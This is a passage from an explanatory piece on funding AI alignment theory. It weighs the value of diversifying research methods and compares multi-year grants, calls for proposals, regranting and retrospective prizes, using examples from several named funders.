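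Suppose the funder replaces one of the two with a theoretical method that has only a 25% chance of working but doesn't depend on that assumption. The chance that at least one method works rises to 62.5%. The theoretical method would be the better second choice if its chance of working were above about 17%.

Real theories are rarely so independent. Debate needs a human judge, or a model trained to imitate one, so it may share some weaknesses with training on human ratings. Theorists can also share a wrong definition, and both kinds of research fail if companies ignore the results. The argument is strongest for theory whose assumptions differ from those behind current methods. Agent foundations fits that description better than most, though it may also be the least likely to work.

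### Grants, calls, regrants and prizes

Long theoretical projects are best suited to a grant that lasts several years and doesn't tie the group to particular results. Open Philanthropy's 2017 grant to MIRI was of this kind and went mostly to salaries. Such a grant lets researchers abandon a bad definition without asking permission, but the funder has to judge them before they have much work to show.

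A call for proposals invites researchers to apply for funding to work on subjects the funder has chosen. Applicants to Open Philanthropy's 2025 call first submitted a 300-word outline, and grants for single projects typically covered six months to two years. A joint call by Schmidt Sciences, Google DeepMind and others in 2026 offered up to $1 million over one or two years. These terms suit a mathematician who already has a precise question, but a theorist who may need two years to find the right one would have little to put in the outline. Iliad's open call is more flexible because it has no deadline and accepts individuals outside universities.

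Regranting means giving several people their own budgets and letting each make grants independently. The Survival and Flourishing Fund does this through its speculation grants, which don't have to wait for a funding round. About 40 people can approve them, each with a budget of roughly $400,000 to $500,000. A theorist with an unusual idea needs to convince only one of them, and can look for one who understands the subject. But employing three people for a year at $150,000 each would take $450,000, about one person's whole budget, so regrants are better for starting a theory project than for sustaining it. A speculation grant also guarantees the applicant's eligibility for the next S-process round, which offers larger sums.

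A retrospective prize pays for work after it is finished, so funders don't have to predict which research will succeed. Judges of theoretical work can also wait until experimenters have tried to use a result, which may make its value much clearer. The Corrigibility Research Fund had awarded $75,000 in retrospective prizes by the end of September 2026. In 2016, MIRI told Open Philanthropy that it would like to put $5 million into prizes for open technical questions.

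Somebody still has to support researchers while they work toward a prize. A theorist who needs $100,000 a year for ten years, and has a 10% chance of winning, would need a prize of $10 million to break even on average. Few people could work that long without other income, so prizes mainly suit mathematicians with secure jobs, especially when the problem is precise enough for everyone to agree on what counts as a solution. For other theorists, a prize works better as a supplement to salaried research. A prize that pays out within a year or two could also help an unknown researcher persuade a larger funder to consider their next proposal.
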